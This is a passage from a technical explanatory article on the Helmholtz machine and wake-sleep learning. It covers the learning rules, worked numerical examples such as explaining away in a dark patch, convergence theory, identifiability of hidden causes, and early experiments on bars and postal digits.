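This formula, known as a delta rule, follows from the cost. The log probability of the state s_j is log p_j when the unit is on and log(1 − p_j) when it is off. A small increase in the unit's total input changes the first in proportion to 1 − p_j and the second in proportion to −p_j, and s_j − p_j equals the correct factor in both cases. The factor s_k appears because the weight w_kj contributes to the total input only when unit k is on.

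The entropy of the recognition model does not depend on the generative weights, so changing these weights lowers F only by lowering the average of C(h,x). The wake phase therefore follows the slope of the free energy exactly, apart from random variation between samples. The procedure is still strange, and Hinton calls the underlying idea "crazy" in his later lecture *The wake-sleep algorithm*. The learning rule would be the right one for making the images more probable if the hidden states came from the true posterior, but they come from an approximation that is easy to compute.

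It can still work because of the divergence term in F. Between two generative models that make the real images equally probable, the wake phase favours the one whose posterior is closer to the recognition model's current output. Statisticians normally adjust an approximation to fit the true distribution. Here the target is the posterior of a generative model that is still learning, so it can also move towards the approximation.

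**The sleep phase** trains the recognition weights and uses no real images.

1. The units in the top layer come on or stay off at random according to their generative biases.
2. The generative weights set the states of each lower layer in turn, down to the pixels. The result is a fantasy.
3. For every hidden unit k, the recognition weights give the probability q_k that it would be on, given the states in the layer below it.
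4. Each recognition weight, from a unit j to a unit k in the layer above, changes by

Δw_jk = ε s_j (s_k − q_k)

This is the delta rule again, with the layers reversed. The target s_k is the state that actually helped produce the fantasy. Because the machine generated the fantasy, its units still hold the correct states, which it can use as training targets.

The sleep phase maximises the average of log q(h|x) over fantasies. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) explains why this suits causes that are either present or absent. Methods that train a recognition model directly on the free energy usually need its random output to vary smoothly with its weights, but an on/off unit jumps from one state to the other. In the sleep phase, the recognition model only has to assign probabilities to states that the generative model has already chosen, so it doesn't need to produce any random output. The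 drawback is that the sleep phase measures the divergence in the opposite direction from the free energy, so the two phases do not have quite the same objective.

Both rules are local, so changing a connection requires only the states of the two units it joins and the probability that the receiving unit would be on. Backpropagation, the standard method for supervised training, also has to carry error signals from the output back through every layer, so a weight near the input changes according to errors several layers away. Wake-sleep avoids this because the recognition weights provide a target state for every unit in the wake phase, and the generative weights do so in the sleep phase.

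In the wake phase, a unit's state comes from the recognition weights, but the learning rule compares that state with a probability computed from the generative weights. Local learning therefore still requires keeping the unit's recognition and generative inputs separate.

Training commonly starts with all the weights at 0, so every unit has an even chance of being on and the first fantasies are pure noise. Kirby's nine-pixel machine began by producing all 512 possible images equally often. Only the wake phase makes progress at first, because the noise has no structure for the sleep phase to invert. The wake phase adjusts the pixel biases to match how often each pixel is on in the real images. The hidden units in a layer get the same weight changes on average, and they start to differ only because their states are chosen at random. Once they differ, the fantasies begin to have some structure,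 and the sleep phase can start to improve the recognition weights.

### Three units by hand

A small example machine has one hidden unit h and two pixels. The generative bias of h is 0, so h is on half the time. Each pixel has a bias of −1 and a generative weight of 2 from h. When h is on, a pixel's total input is 1 and it comes on with probability 0.731. When h is off, the input is −1 and the probability is 0.269. The machine produces the images (1,1) and (0,0) about 30% of the time each, and (1,0) and (0,1) about 20% each. The recognition weights and bias start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1.

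Suppose the wake phase begins with the real image (1,1). The recognition model gives h a 0.5 probability of being on, and the random choice turns it on. The generative weights gave each pixel a 0.731 probability of being on, and both pixels were on, so each weight rises by 0.1 × 1 × (1 − 0.731) = 0.027. The two pixel biases rise by the same amount, and the bias of h rises by 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05. Describing this image with h on took 1.90 bits before the step and takes 1.83 bits after it. If the random choice had left h off, the two generative weights would not have changed, because they carried no signal, and the pixel biases would have risen by 0.073.

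This example of the sleep phase starts from the original generative weights. If h comes on and produces the fantasy (1,0), the second pixel is off although it was more likely to be on. The recognition model gives h a probability of 0.5, but the target is 1 because h was on. The recognition weight from the first pixel and the recognition bias therefore each rise by 0.1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05. The weight from the second pixel stays at 0 because that pixel was off.

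A single step like this is mostly noise, because the fantasy (1,0) is just as likely to come from h being off, and in that case the same weight and bias would fall by 0.05. The consistent information comes from the other images, since h is on for 88% of (1,1) fantasies and only 12% of (0,0) fantasies.

With the generative model held fixed, it is possible to calculate where the recognition weights will end up. By Bayes' rule, each pixel that is on multiplies the odds that h is on by 0.731 / 0.269, which is e, and each pixel that is off divides them by the same number. The logarithm of the odds is therefore

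(2x₁ − 1) + (2x₂ − 1) = 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2

This equals the total input of a recognition unit with two weights of 2 and a bias of −2. Sleep learning tends towards these values, apart from small fluctuations, and a machine that reaches them inverts the generative model perfectly. It gives h a probability of 0.881 for (1,1), 0.5 for either mixed image and 0.119 for (0,0). The inverse can be perfect because there is only one hidden unit. When several causes could each explain the same pixels, a factorial recognition model usually cannot match the posterior.

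The next table shows the free energy of the image (1,1) for three recognition models. Frey and colleagues showed that the free energy is a sum over units, where each unit's term is the divergence between its probability under the recognition weights and its probability under the generative weights. For a pixel, the actual state replaces the recognition probability.

| Recognition model | q(h=1) for (1,1) | Hidden unit (bits) | Two pixels (bits) | Free energy (bits) |
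|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 0.5 | 0.00 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| trained in sleep | 0.881 | 0.47 | 1.25 | 1.72 |
| always picks the cheapest description | 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.90 |

Training the recognition model shortens the description of the image by 0.63 bits without changing the generative weights. Describing the hidden unit now takes some bits, because the recognition model's probability differs from the prior of 0.5, but the description of the pixels shrinks by more than twice that amount. The total is now 1.72 bits, which is the surprise of the image, −log₂ 0.303, and no recognition model can go lower with these generative weights.

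The last row shows an easy mistake that Hinton and colleagues warn against, which is training the recognition weights to always pick the shortest description of each image. Here that means always turning h on. This encodes the pixels in as few bits as possible but gives up the bits that the sender could have recovered from a random choice, so the total is 0.18 bits too high. It also misrepresents the evidence, because about one (1,1) image in eight in this small world comes from h being off.

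### A version without random states

*The Helmholtz Machine*, also published in 1995, trains a similar network without a sleep phase. Its recognition model is deterministic, so a hidden unit takes the value 0.881 instead of coming on with probability 0.881, and passes that value up to the next layer.

In the stochastic machine, the recognition weights would ideally follow the slope of the free energy, as the generative weights do. But changing a recognition weight in a low layer changes the states of every layer above it, and the slope is hard to calculate when those states are random. When the units pass on smooth numbers instead, backpropagation can calculate it. Both sets of weights can then follow the slope of a single approximate objective, and standard optimisation methods can speed up the learning. However, the learning rule is no longer local, and Frey and colleagues considered this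 version much less plausible as a model of the brain.

*Varieties of Helmholtz Machine* (Dayan and Hinton, 1996) describes two further drawbacks. One is that the deterministic machine loses the correlations between hidden layers. Suppose an image leaves a unit in the first hidden layer evenly balanced between on and off, and each state calls for a different explanation in the layer above. The stochastic machine picks one state and then an explanation that fits it, while the deterministic machine passes up the value 0.5 and gets a single compromise between the two explanations.

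The other drawback is that the machine's estimate of the free energy can be too low. This happens in the three-unit machine if each unit replaces random states by their averages. Suppose that the recognition model gives h a probability of 0.7 for the image (1,1). The true free energy is 1.89 bits. If h instead takes the value 0.7, each pixel receives an input of 0.4 and has a probability of 0.599, and the calculation gives 1.60 bits, which is below the true minimum of 1.72. A machine that trains on this estimate can lower it without improving its model. For units like these, the 1995 machine used a better approximation, which treated a unit's total input as having a bell-shaped distribution, but Dayan and Hinton acknowledged that the resulting estimate still carried no guarantee.

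Dayan and Hinton also tried keeping the random states and following the true slope of the free energy, using a method from reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a score for its overall performance. This version needs no sleep phase either, and its learning rule is correct on average. But the only signal the weights into a layer get about all the layers above is a single, very noisy number, which makes learning slow, especially in deep networks. In 1996 they knew of no other way to train the recognition weights correctly. The sleep phase was a compromise that used a slightly wrong goal but gave every unit a clear target.

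### Inverting the model afresh

All these machines do most of the computation for inference during training. After training, they recognise an image in a single upward pass. This is now called amortised inference, because the computation used in training is spread over all the images the network later processes.

Older computer vision programs, from the 1970s on, began a new calculation for each image, as Yuille and Kersten describe in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026). To recover depth from a pair of images, for example, a program would minimise an energy with two parts. One part required matching points in the two images to look alike, and the other required depth to vary smoothly. In hindsight, these were a likelihood and a prior. The program had no recognition weights, so it had to search again for the lowest energy for each new pair.

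Analysis by synthesis is a version of this approach that uses the generative model to check guesses. Yuille and Kersten had argued for it twenty years earlier in *Vision as Bayesian inference* (2006). In one of their examples, simple processing finds edges in an image of a letter and groups them into bars, which suggest an E, an F or just a set of parallel bars. The program then compares what each of these would look like with the actual image and chooses F because it accounts for almost all the features. In another example, the early stages propose a face in the bark of a tree, and the program rejects it because a model of tree texture explains that part of the image better.

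For photographs, the system that Yuille and Kersten describe makes many small changes to its current interpretation, such as adding or removing an object or shifting a boundary. It accepts or rejects each change at random, with probabilities that depend on how well the generative model explains the result. Given enough time, this procedure produces samples from the true posterior. If the early evidence is strong enough, the system can accept a proposal without checking it.

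In Helmholtz's account of the stereoscopic crystals, he tested his idea of their shape while he was looking at them, which is closer to analysis by synthesis than to the Helmholtz machine. The machine uses its generative weights during training, but once trained it recognises images with its recognition weights alone. Frey and colleagues considered this a weakness of their algorithm because it cannot explain how expectations influence what people see as they look.

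The two approaches also respond differently when the world changes. Suppose the light in the shaded-disc example starts coming from below most of the time. A system that calculates each answer afresh needs only a new value for the prior on light, and its next answer will be right. In a Helmholtz machine, the generative weights would have to learn the new prior, and the recognition weights would then have to learn it from new fantasies. In an example from Yuille and Kersten's 2026 article, separate models of the prior and likelihood made it easy to move an edge detector from pictures of house interiors to ones of the countryside.

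The main argument for the wake-sleep algorithm is speed. Dayan and Hinton discuss Gibbs sampling, which sets one hidden unit at a time at random, with a probability that depends on the current states of all the others. The states eventually become samples from the posterior, but it is hard to know how long that takes. The Boltzmann machine, an earlier network that also had phases called wake and sleep, relied on Gibbs sampling. Its learning rule used the difference between two noisy measurements, one from each phase, and this difference became small compared with the noise as learning went on. The Helmholtz machine gets its recognition samples in one pass and does not subtract one noisy measurement from another.

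Dayan and Hinton combined the two approaches by letting the recognition model make a first guess at the hidden states and then improving the guess with Gibbs sampling. They reported that this worked "surprisingly well". With enough sampling, the recognition model's errors no longer affect what the generative model learns, and a good first guess reduces the amount of sampling needed.

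## What the mathematics guarantees and what it cannot

The wake phase follows the slope of the free energy, but the sleep phase follows the slope of a slightly different quantity, so training could miss the best model the network can represent. Even if training finds that model, its hidden causes could be wrong, because the free energy measures only how well a model describes the images. A better algorithm can fix the first problem, but even a perfect one would not fix the second.

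### Three gaps in the sleep phase

Hinton and colleagues pointed out that one weakness of their algorithm is that the sleep phase trains the recognition weights on fantasies, the images the machine generates itself, although it has to recognise real ones. Early in training the two look very different. This mismatch matters only because a limited recognition network cannot be exactly right for every image. It has to compromise, and sleep training favours the images that the generative model produces often, which may be rare in the world.

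Training the recognition weights on real images is hard because nobody knows the correct hidden states for a real image. In a later variant called reweighted wake-sleep, the recognition model proposes several sets of hidden states for each real image, and training gives more weight to those the generative model supports. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Inclusive KL Minimization in Amortized Variational Inference* (2024) describes a flaw in this method. Because the recognition model learns from its own proposals, its probability can collapse onto too few explanations. The paper's fix is to draw the proposals from the prior instead, which takes more computation.

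Fantasies also have the advantage that the machine can make as many as it needs. In one test in *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference* (2022), a trained generative model made 10,000 images, which then served as the real data for training new recognition models. Those trained on fresh fantasies described 1,000 new images in fewer bits than one trained only on the 10,000. The generative model matched the data perfectly because it had made the "real" images, whereas a machine early in training has a much less accurate model.

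Another gap is that the sleep phase reverses the KL divergence, reducing KL(p‖q) when the free energy contains KL(q‖p). KL(p‖q) penalises overconfidence heavily, so a recognition model trained in sleep tends to spread its probability too widely, while one trained on the free energy tends to be too sure of itself. McNamara, Loper and Regier (2025), in *Globally Convergent Variational Inference*, consider spreading too widely the more desirable error.

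The last gap is that the recognition model treats the units within a layer as independent, while the true posterior often links them.

If the recognition model can output the exact posterior for every image, all three gaps close, and both divergences are zero at the same weights, whichever images the machine trains on. Otherwise, the sleep phase can raise the free energy that the wake phase has just lowered, and there may be no single objective that falls from one round to the next. Variational autoencoders, a later family of networks, avoid this by training both the recognition and generative models to lower the free energy. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2017) note in *On Unifying Deep Generative Models* that, as a result, these networks cannot learn from their own fantasies.

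### A dark patch with two possible causes

Suppose a patch in an image is dark if a shadow falls on it, someone has painted it, or both. Shadow and paint are independent, and each is present with probability 0.1. The patch is then dark 19% of the time: 9% from shadow alone, 9% from paint alone and 1% from both.

Given a dark patch, the probability of a shadow is 0.10 / 0.19 = 0.526, and the probability of paint is the same. But if someone finds paint on the patch, the probability of a shadow drops back to 0.1, because the paint already accounts for the darkness. This effect is called explaining away. Dayan and Hinton used the same probabilities to show that no setting of the recognition weights in an ordinary Helmholtz machine can represent it.

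In the sleep phase, the delta rule moves each unit's probability towards the share of dark fantasies in which its cause was present. That share is 0.526 for both causes. The next table compares the result with the true posterior and with the independent recognition model that has the lowest free energy.

| Shadow | Paint | True posterior | Trained in sleep | Lowest free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
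| no | no | 0 | 0.224 | 0 |
| yes | no | 0.474 | 0.249 | 0.9 |
| no | yes | 0.474 | 0.249 | 0 |
| yes | yes | 0.053 | 0.277 | 0.1 |

The sleep-trained model gives each cause the right probability on its own but gets the combinations wrong. It infers both causes 28% of the time, about five times too often, and neither cause, which is impossible, 22% of the time. The model with the lowest free energy never infers an impossible scene, because it gives the shadow a probability of 1 and paint its prior probability of 0.1. It could equally well have given paint a probability of 1. Nothing in the image favours either cause, so the starting weights and chance determine which one gets it.

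Strictly, the sleep-trained model has an infinite free energy, because it gives probability to something that cannot happen. In a machine built from on/off units, nothing is quite impossible, so the free energy is large but finite. With the generative weights that Dayan and Hinton used for the event, it is about 4.9 bits for a dark patch, compared with 3.3 for the best independent model and 2.4 for the exact posterior.

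These errors can then make even a correct generative model worse. Suppose that it starts out exactly right and that each phase runs until its weights stop changing. After the first sleep phase, the recognition model infers that neither cause is present for 22% of dark patches. The wake phase trains the generative model on these inferences, after which it gives an unshaded, unpainted patch a 5% chance of being dark. It now produces dark patches 23% of the time instead of the correct 19%.

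Over the following rounds, the probability of each cause falls to 0.082, then 0.072, and eventually to zero, while the chance of a dark patch without any cause rises to 19%. The model then fits the data perfectly again. Its recognition model is also exact, because there are no causes left to infer.

This is an extreme case of the wake phase's bias towards generative models that the recognition model can invert easily. Hinton and colleagues saw this bias as a partial remedy, since it pushes the posteriors towards independence. Training on real images usually counteracts the loss of causes, because a model without causes describes the images badly. The outcome can also be good. In a model trained on images of bars, the remaining divergence was only 0.08 bits. But the bias favours causes that are easy to infer, and these may not be the real ones.

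Dayan and Hinton proposed adding a "dangling" unit to the recognition model. It comes on half the time when the patch is dark, and its state determines whether the model infers shadow or paint, so the two units above it can take opposite states. The unit plays no part in generating the patch, and the ordinary wake-sleep algorithm can train it. But a large network might need an unreasonable number of these units.

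In *Flexible and accurate inference and learning for deep generative models*, Vértes and Sahani (2018) changed the recognition model's output from one probability for each unit to the expected values of many functions of the hidden states. For the dark patch, the model would need to output only one more number, the probability that both causes are present (0.053), which together with the probability of each cause (0.526) determines the whole posterior. Their method uses a large set of random functions, so nobody has to know in advance which combinations matter.

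### When training reaches the best fit

The standard way to fit a model with hidden causes is the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between computing the exact posterior and refitting the generative model to it. The probability of the training data never falls, and the setting that maximises it is called the maximum-likelihood solution. *Two related subjects of the EM algorithm* (Ikeda, 1999) explains that wake-sleep is a different algorithm, and recalls that people believed it must converge too because it looks so much like EM. The wake phase corresponds to EM's refitting step, but the sleep phase does not correspond to the other step because it uses the reversed divergence.

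Researchers first looked for a convergence proof in a much simpler machine, a linear version of the Helmholtz machine that learns with the delta rule alone. Neal and Dayan (1997), in *Factor Analysis Using Delta-Rule Wake-Sleep Learning*, applied it to factor analysis, a statistical method that explains correlations between measurements by a few hidden quantities. For example, a single ability might explain why the same people do well on several tests. The algorithm worked in practice, but they had no general proof that it converges.

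Ikeda, Amari and Nakahara (1998), in *Convergence of The Wake-Sleep Algorithm*, proved that the algorithm converges for a model with a single hidden factor. They could not find a quantity that falls at every step, so they studied how the free energy changes when the steps are infinitely small. Changes in the generative weights, the generative noise and the recognition weights never raise it, but changes in the recognition model's noise level sometimes do. However, the recognition weights settle at the right values whatever that noise level is, and the noise level then settles at the right value too.

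Wake-sleep works for factor analysis because the posterior is a bell curve whose centre is a weighted sum of the measurements, and a linear recognition model can match that exactly. Ikeda and colleagues showed that if the weighted sum is instead passed through a curved function, the two directions of the divergence between the recognition model and the posterior have their minimum at different weights, and wake-sleep no longer reaches the maximum-likelihood solution.

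They also suggested a safer procedure, in which the machine "sleeps well" by staying in the sleep phase until the recognition weights stop changing. If the recognition model can represent the posterior, this procedure is a form of EM and has the same guarantee. Otherwise, longer sleep does not help. In the dark patch example, the model drifted away from the correct one even though every sleep phase ran to the end.

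Later work used information geometry, which treats probability distributions as points in a curved space. *On the Locality of the Natural Gradient for Deep Learning* (Ay, 2020) describes the wake phase as an approximation to the true slope of the fit. The approximation is more accurate when KL(p‖q), averaged over the model's fantasies, is smaller. The sleep phase reduces this same quantity, which gives a justification for using the "wrong" direction. Accuracy again requires a recognition model rich enough to represent the posteriors. In *Natural Reweighted Wake-Sleep*, Várady, Volpi and colleagues (2020) used the same geometry to choose better training steps, measuring each change by its effect on the distribution instead of on the weights. Their machines learned faster and fitted the data better, but these experimental results don't prove convergence.

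McNamara and colleagues proved a stronger result about the sleep phase alone, with the generative model held fixed. If the recognition model outputs a distribution from one of the common families, the sleep-phase loss is a bowl-shaped function of those outputs, with at most one lowest point. They also showed that, in the limit of infinite width, gradient descent on a network with one hidden layer gets as close to that point as desired. Methods that minimize the free energy usually have no such guarantee, because they can get stuck in a poor local minimum.

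For the dark patch, the sleep cost has one minimum, at 0.526 for each cause, while the free energy has two equally good minima. Sleep training will reliably find its single minimum, but the recognition model then infers impossible scenes. The theorem also doesn't cover a generative model that changes between sleep phases, as the one in a Helmholtz machine does.

There is still no general guarantee for machines like those of 1995. *Generative Flow Networks* notes that wake-sleep, unlike EM, need not reach a maximum of the likelihood. Frey and Hinton (1998) wrote in *Variational Learning in Nonlinear Gaussian Belief Networks* that the recognition network's approximation was "often poor" and that training the network was not guaranteed to improve the approximation.

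### Different causes, identical images

Better recognition models can narrow these gaps, and a large enough network with enough data may come close to the best fit. Dayan and Hinton hoped this would also reveal the true causes, because with enough data the way the images really arose is almost certainly the most efficient way to describe them. Even if they were right, other descriptions could be just as efficient.

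The dark patch, for example, is dark 19% of the time, which fits both a model with two causes of probability 0.1 each and a model with one cause of probability 0.19. More data of the same kind can't show which model is right.

One might expect richer data to settle the matter, but this is not always so. Take two neighbouring patches with brightnesses x₁ and x₂, measured from their averages. In model A, a light brightens both patches, and a coat of paint brightens the first as much as it darkens the second. If h₁ is the paint and h₂ is the light, then

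x₁ = h₂ + h₁

x₂ = h₂ − h₁

In model B there is no shared light, and each patch has a cause of its own:

x₁ = √2 g₁

x₂ = √2 g₂

Suppose all four causes are independent and Gaussian (distributed along a bell curve), with mean 0 and variance 1. Under model A, each brightness has variance 1 + 1 = 2, and the covariance of the two brightnesses is 1 − 1 = 0. Model B gives the same variances and covariance. Means, variances and covariances completely determine a Gaussian distribution, so the two models produce the same images equally often.

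The models are related by a 45-degree rotation of the axes, which turns the coordinates h₁ and h₂ into g₁ and g₂. Any other angle would give another model that fits just as well, so there are infinitely many. In general, if a matrix A turns Gaussian causes into images, the distribution of the images depends on A only through AAᵀ. Replacing A with AQ, where Q is a rotation, leaves that distribution unchanged because (AQ)(AQ)ᵀ = AQQᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ.

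Suppose both patches are one unit brighter than average. A perfect recognition model for A outputs a light of strength 1 and no paint, while one for B outputs two separate causes, each of strength 0.71. Both outputs are exact posteriors under their own models, and the image takes the same number of bits to encode either way. A machine that learned model B would have the lowest possible free energy even though none of its units represented the light.

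This ambiguity affects factor analysis, the model for which Neal and Dayan showed that wake-sleep works. The model assumes Gaussian hidden factors, so when there are two or more, the data don't determine their rotation. Ikeda and colleagues proved convergence for a single factor, where only the sign is undetermined.

The problem arises because the causes follow a bell curve. If light and paint instead each take the value +1 or −1 with equal probability, model A produces four images, with brightnesses (2, 0), (0, 2), (0, −2) and (−2, 0), so one patch is always at its average. If the causes in model B also take only these two values, both patches are always √2 away from their averages. A few images are enough to tell the models apart. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, proves the general result for images that are weighted sums of independent causes. If none of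 the causes is Gaussian, the data determine them except for their order, scale, sign and starting point. These ambiguities are harmless because the order and units of the causes are arbitrary.

Images are rarely weighted sums of their causes, however. Shadows have edges, and objects hide one another. Once the generative model can be any smooth function, the rotation comes back for almost every distribution, as Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999. Manring and Huang (2026), in *Kinks vs. Smoothness*, explain the construction:

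1. Stretch each cause until its values follow a bell curve.
2. Rotate the stretched causes.
3. Undo the stretching, so that each new cause has the distribution of the old one.

Suppose paint and light are independent and each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an image has average paint (0.5) and strong light (0.9). Stretching both ranges into bell curves turns these values into 0 and 1.28. A 45-degree rotation gives 0.91 and 0.91, and undoing the stretching gives 0.82 and 0.82. The scene now has two moderately strong causes instead of one average and one strong. Across all scenes, the new causes are still independent and evenly spread, and a generative model flexible enough to unscramble them can produce the same images.

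In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues studied the same kind of problem in modern networks, focusing on "disentangled" representations, in which each hidden unit stands for one factor of the scene, such as its lighting. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) summarises their result as showing that unsupervised learning generally cannot determine such a representation without additional structure. A network may still find the real causes, but a good fit is no evidence that it has, and any success depends on something other than the fit, such as the choice of architecture.

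### What can settle the matter

Some of the additional structure comes from knowing that conditions vary. Suppose the two patches are photographed indoors and outdoors, and the light has variance 1 indoors and 4 outdoors, while the paint has variance 1 in both places. Outdoors, the covariance of the two brightnesses is 4 − 1 = 3. Model A fits both places. Model B gives each patch its own independent cause, so it predicts a covariance of 0 in both places, which is wrong outdoors. If the variances of light and paint had both risen to 4, the covariance would have stayed at 0 and both models would still fit, so the conditions have to change the causes in different ways.

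Hyvärinen and colleagues in 2019, and Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues in 2020, proved much more general versions of this for nonlinear models. *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (2026) states the condition in the 2020 theorem. The distribution of the hidden causes must depend, in a sufficiently rich way, on another variable that the learner observes. This variable breaks the symmetry between rotated models.

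Whether such learning counts as learning "without labels" depends on where the variable comes from. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) mentions "labels" as another name for it. If a person sorts the photographs into indoor and outdoor ones, the person is supplying labels in the ordinary sense, even though those labels don't describe light or paint. Manring and Huang's examples also include an observation's position in a time series and the observation just before it, both of which a video camera provides without a teacher. The 1995 machine was trained on separate images in no particular order, so it had neither.

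Interventions also provide information. Someone who switches off the lamp and sees both patches darken together has good reason to prefer model A. Helmholtz's perceivers get this kind of evidence by moving, but the Helmholtz machine cannot act. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) covers hidden causes that influence one another. It proves that data from a stated minimum number of environments are enough to identify the causes and the graph of their influences, up to a limited ambiguity. Like most results in this field, the theorem assumes infinite data.

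Several views of one scene can help too. Two photographs of the same object share its shape but may differ in lighting, so what stays the same may reflect one cause and what changes another. *Learning Robust Intervention Representations with Delta Embeddings* (2025) cites proofs that this can work with contrastive learning, which trains a network to respond similarly to altered copies of one image. The proofs require the alterations to act like interventions on the causes, so a programmer who chooses to change the colours and not the shape is already supplying some information about which causes to separate. However, according to *Causal Discovery for Linear Models with Latent Confounding* (2026), the order and scale of the recovered causes may differ from one view to the next.

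A learner can also do without extra data if it makes stronger assumptions about how causes produce images. One such assumption is sparsity, which means that each cause affects only a few parts of the image. In the two-patch example, a learner that assumes sparsity would choose model B, where each cause affects one patch. This choice is correct only if the world is sparse in that way. If a light actually shines on both patches, the learner will be confident in the wrong model.

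Manring and Huang's theorem needs neither sparsity nor extra data. It applies, for example, to causes with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak where the bell curve is rounded. On a plot of two such causes, the peaks form ridges along the axes. Rotating the causes moves the ridges off the axes, and the theorem assumes a generative model too smooth to create or remove them. Any alternative set of causes must therefore have its ridges on the same lines, so it can differ only in order, sign and starting point.

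They acknowledge that this result is fragile. Over a limited range of values, very smooth functions can approximate the scrambled models arbitrarily closely, so a real network, which fits its data only approximately, might end up near one of them. The theorem also assumes that different causes always produce different images. The shaded disc violates this assumption, because a bump lit from above and a dent lit from below look the same.

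A learner may not need to identify every cause. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) points to work from 2025 on cases where the data determine the relations between hidden states but leave the states themselves ambiguous. In the two-patch example, rotation changes the values of the causes but not the distances between scenes, so models A and B agree about which images come from similar scenes and how similar they are. This agreement is close to what Helmholtz expected of signs, but it is less useful for finding the unit that stands for light. It holds only for simple rotations like this one, because the stretching in the nonlinear construction also changes the distances.

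## Experiments with wake-sleep machines and their successors

When experimenters generate the training images themselves, they know the hidden causes and can calculate the best possible score. They can then check whether a machine has learned the right causes and how close its score comes to the best.

### Images with known causes

The test images of bars in the 1995 paper had 4 × 4 pixels. A program chose vertical or horizontal, then decided separately whether to draw each of the four bars in that direction. This can produce at most 30 different images. Hinton and colleagues trained a network with 16 pixel units, eight hidden units and one top unit on 2 million examples. It learned the correct model, with the top unit setting the direction and the hidden units drawing the bars. The divergence between the images it generated and the real images was only 0.10 bits.

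The experimenters gave the network a lot of help. It had one hidden unit for each of the eight possible bars and one top unit for the choice of direction. The generative biases of the hidden units started at −3, so each unit initially came on only about 5% of the time, which favoured explanations with few bars. The experimenters also kept the weights to the pixels positive, so a unit could add to the picture but not cancel what another unit had added. This constraint produced the readable solution. Without it, the network fitted the images in a more complicated way and needed more top units.

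Frey and colleagues later made the task harder. Their images had 16 × 16 pixels, each bar in the chosen direction appeared with probability 0.25, and each pixel outside the bars was on with probability 0.25. The best possible free energy for these images is 170 bits, the average number of random bits that the drawing program uses for each image. The pixels outside the bars account for about 156 of these bits, the choice of bars for 13, and the choice of direction for 1. A model based only on how often each pixel is on would need 253 bits.

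The network had 36 hidden units and four top units, more than it needed. With positive weights, low starting biases and different learning rates for different layers, its free energy reached 170 bits in a run of a million rounds. Of the 36 hidden units, 32 each learned to draw one bar, and the other four stayed off. One of the top units controlled the direction of the bars. The recognition model could remove the noise from an image by working out which bars were present. It sometimes missed a bar, and in two of the 48 images shown it found one in the wrong direction, where the random pixels resembled a bar.

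This is better evidence than the small test, because nobody gave the network the right number of units. The network also had no information about which pixels were neighbours, so shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would have made the bars invisible to a person without changing how well the network learned.

When Frey and colleagues removed the special settings, the network could not separate horizontal bars from vertical ones even after 5 million rounds. Some hidden units learned to erase bars that others had drawn. The network still reached a free energy of 190 bits, about three quarters of the way from the 253-bit model to the optimum of 170. A researcher who did not know the optimum could easily have taken this for a success.

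*The Helmholtz Machine* tested the deterministic version of the machine on a different task, the shifter problem. Each image contained a pattern of random dots and a copy of it shifted one pixel to the left or right. No single pixel reveals the direction, because each is on equally often for both shifts. The evidence is in pairs of pixels, such as a dot in the original and a dot one place to the right in the copy. The hidden units learned to detect such shifts, but the network used two top units to represent the direction, which is a single cause with two values. The number of units in a trained network is therefore not a reliable count of the causes it has found.

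### Handwritten digits

The best-known result from 1995 involved classifying handwritten digits from the US Postal Service. Hinton and colleagues trained ten networks, one for each digit, on 700 examples each. Every network had hidden layers of 16, 16 and 4 units. To classify a new image, they estimated how many bits each network needed to describe it and chose the digit whose network needed the fewest. This is roughly Bayes' rule with equal priors for the ten digits, because a short description means the image is probable under that digit's model.

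This method got 4.8% of the test images wrong. Nearest-neighbour classification, which gives an image the label of the most similar training example, got 6.7% wrong. A supervised network with one hidden layer got at least 5.6% wrong, even though the experimenters used the test images to choose its size, training time and a setting that keeps its weights small. This tuning favoured the supervised network, because it makes the network look better than it would on new images.

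However, the experimenters used labels to sort the training images, so the result does not show that a machine can learn to recognise digits without labels. Together, the ten networks form a generative model whose top-level cause is the identity of the digit. People supplied that identity, and wake-sleep learned only how examples of the same digit vary.

Hinton and colleagues also trained a single network on all 7,000 images without sorting them. They measured only how well it compressed new images.

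| Model | Labels used to sort the images | Bits per test image |
|---|---|---|
| How often each pixel is on | no | 59.0 |
| Single network | no | 37.3 |
| Ten networks | yes | 33.8 |

The figure for the ten networks includes the 3.3 bits needed to identify the network in use. Sorting by label therefore appears to save 3.5 bits per image, but some of that saving may come from size, because the ten networks have 13,440 generative connections in total, compared with 3,584 in the single network.

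The single network learned a lot about handwriting without labels, since it saved more than a third of the bits. It is unclear whether it discovered that there are ten kinds of digit. The experimenters did not report using its hidden states to classify anything, and the 190-bit network trained on bars shows that a network can compress well and still learn the wrong causes.

### Slower and simpler methods

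Wake-sleep uses approximations to gain speed, and the resulting loss of accuracy can be measured. *Does the Wake-sleep Algorithm Produce Good Density Estimators?* (Frey, Hinton and Dayan, 1996) compared it with two slower ways of fitting the same kind of generative model, Gibbs sampling and the mean-field method. The mean-field method, like wake-sleep, treats the hidden units as independent, but it computes their probabilities afresh for each image instead of using a recognition network.

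They also included two simpler models. A mixture model assumes that each image belongs to one of a fixed number of clusters, so only one cause is active at a time. A fully visible belief network has no hidden causes and predicts each pixel from the ones before it, much as a language model predicts the next word from earlier ones.

Five of the seven data sets were artificial, with 100 pixels per image and 10,000 training examples, and the other two used the postal digits. The table shows the average number of bits needed for a test image on five of the seven sets, with training hours in brackets. The mixture model and the fully visible network took about an hour at most.

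| Method | One cluster at a time | 20 independent causes | Ten separate parts | Single digits | Pairs of digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake-sleep | 42.7 (8) | 65.2 (3) | 38.6 (4) | 39.1 (2) | 80.4 (7) |
| Gibbs sampling | 44.1 (131) | 63.9 (240) | 40.3 (145) | too slow | too slow |
| Mean field | 42.2 (68) | 64.7 (80) | 38.7 (89) | 39.5 (38) | 80.7 (104) |
| Mixture | 36.7 | 74.0 | 49.6 | 37.5 | 92.7 |
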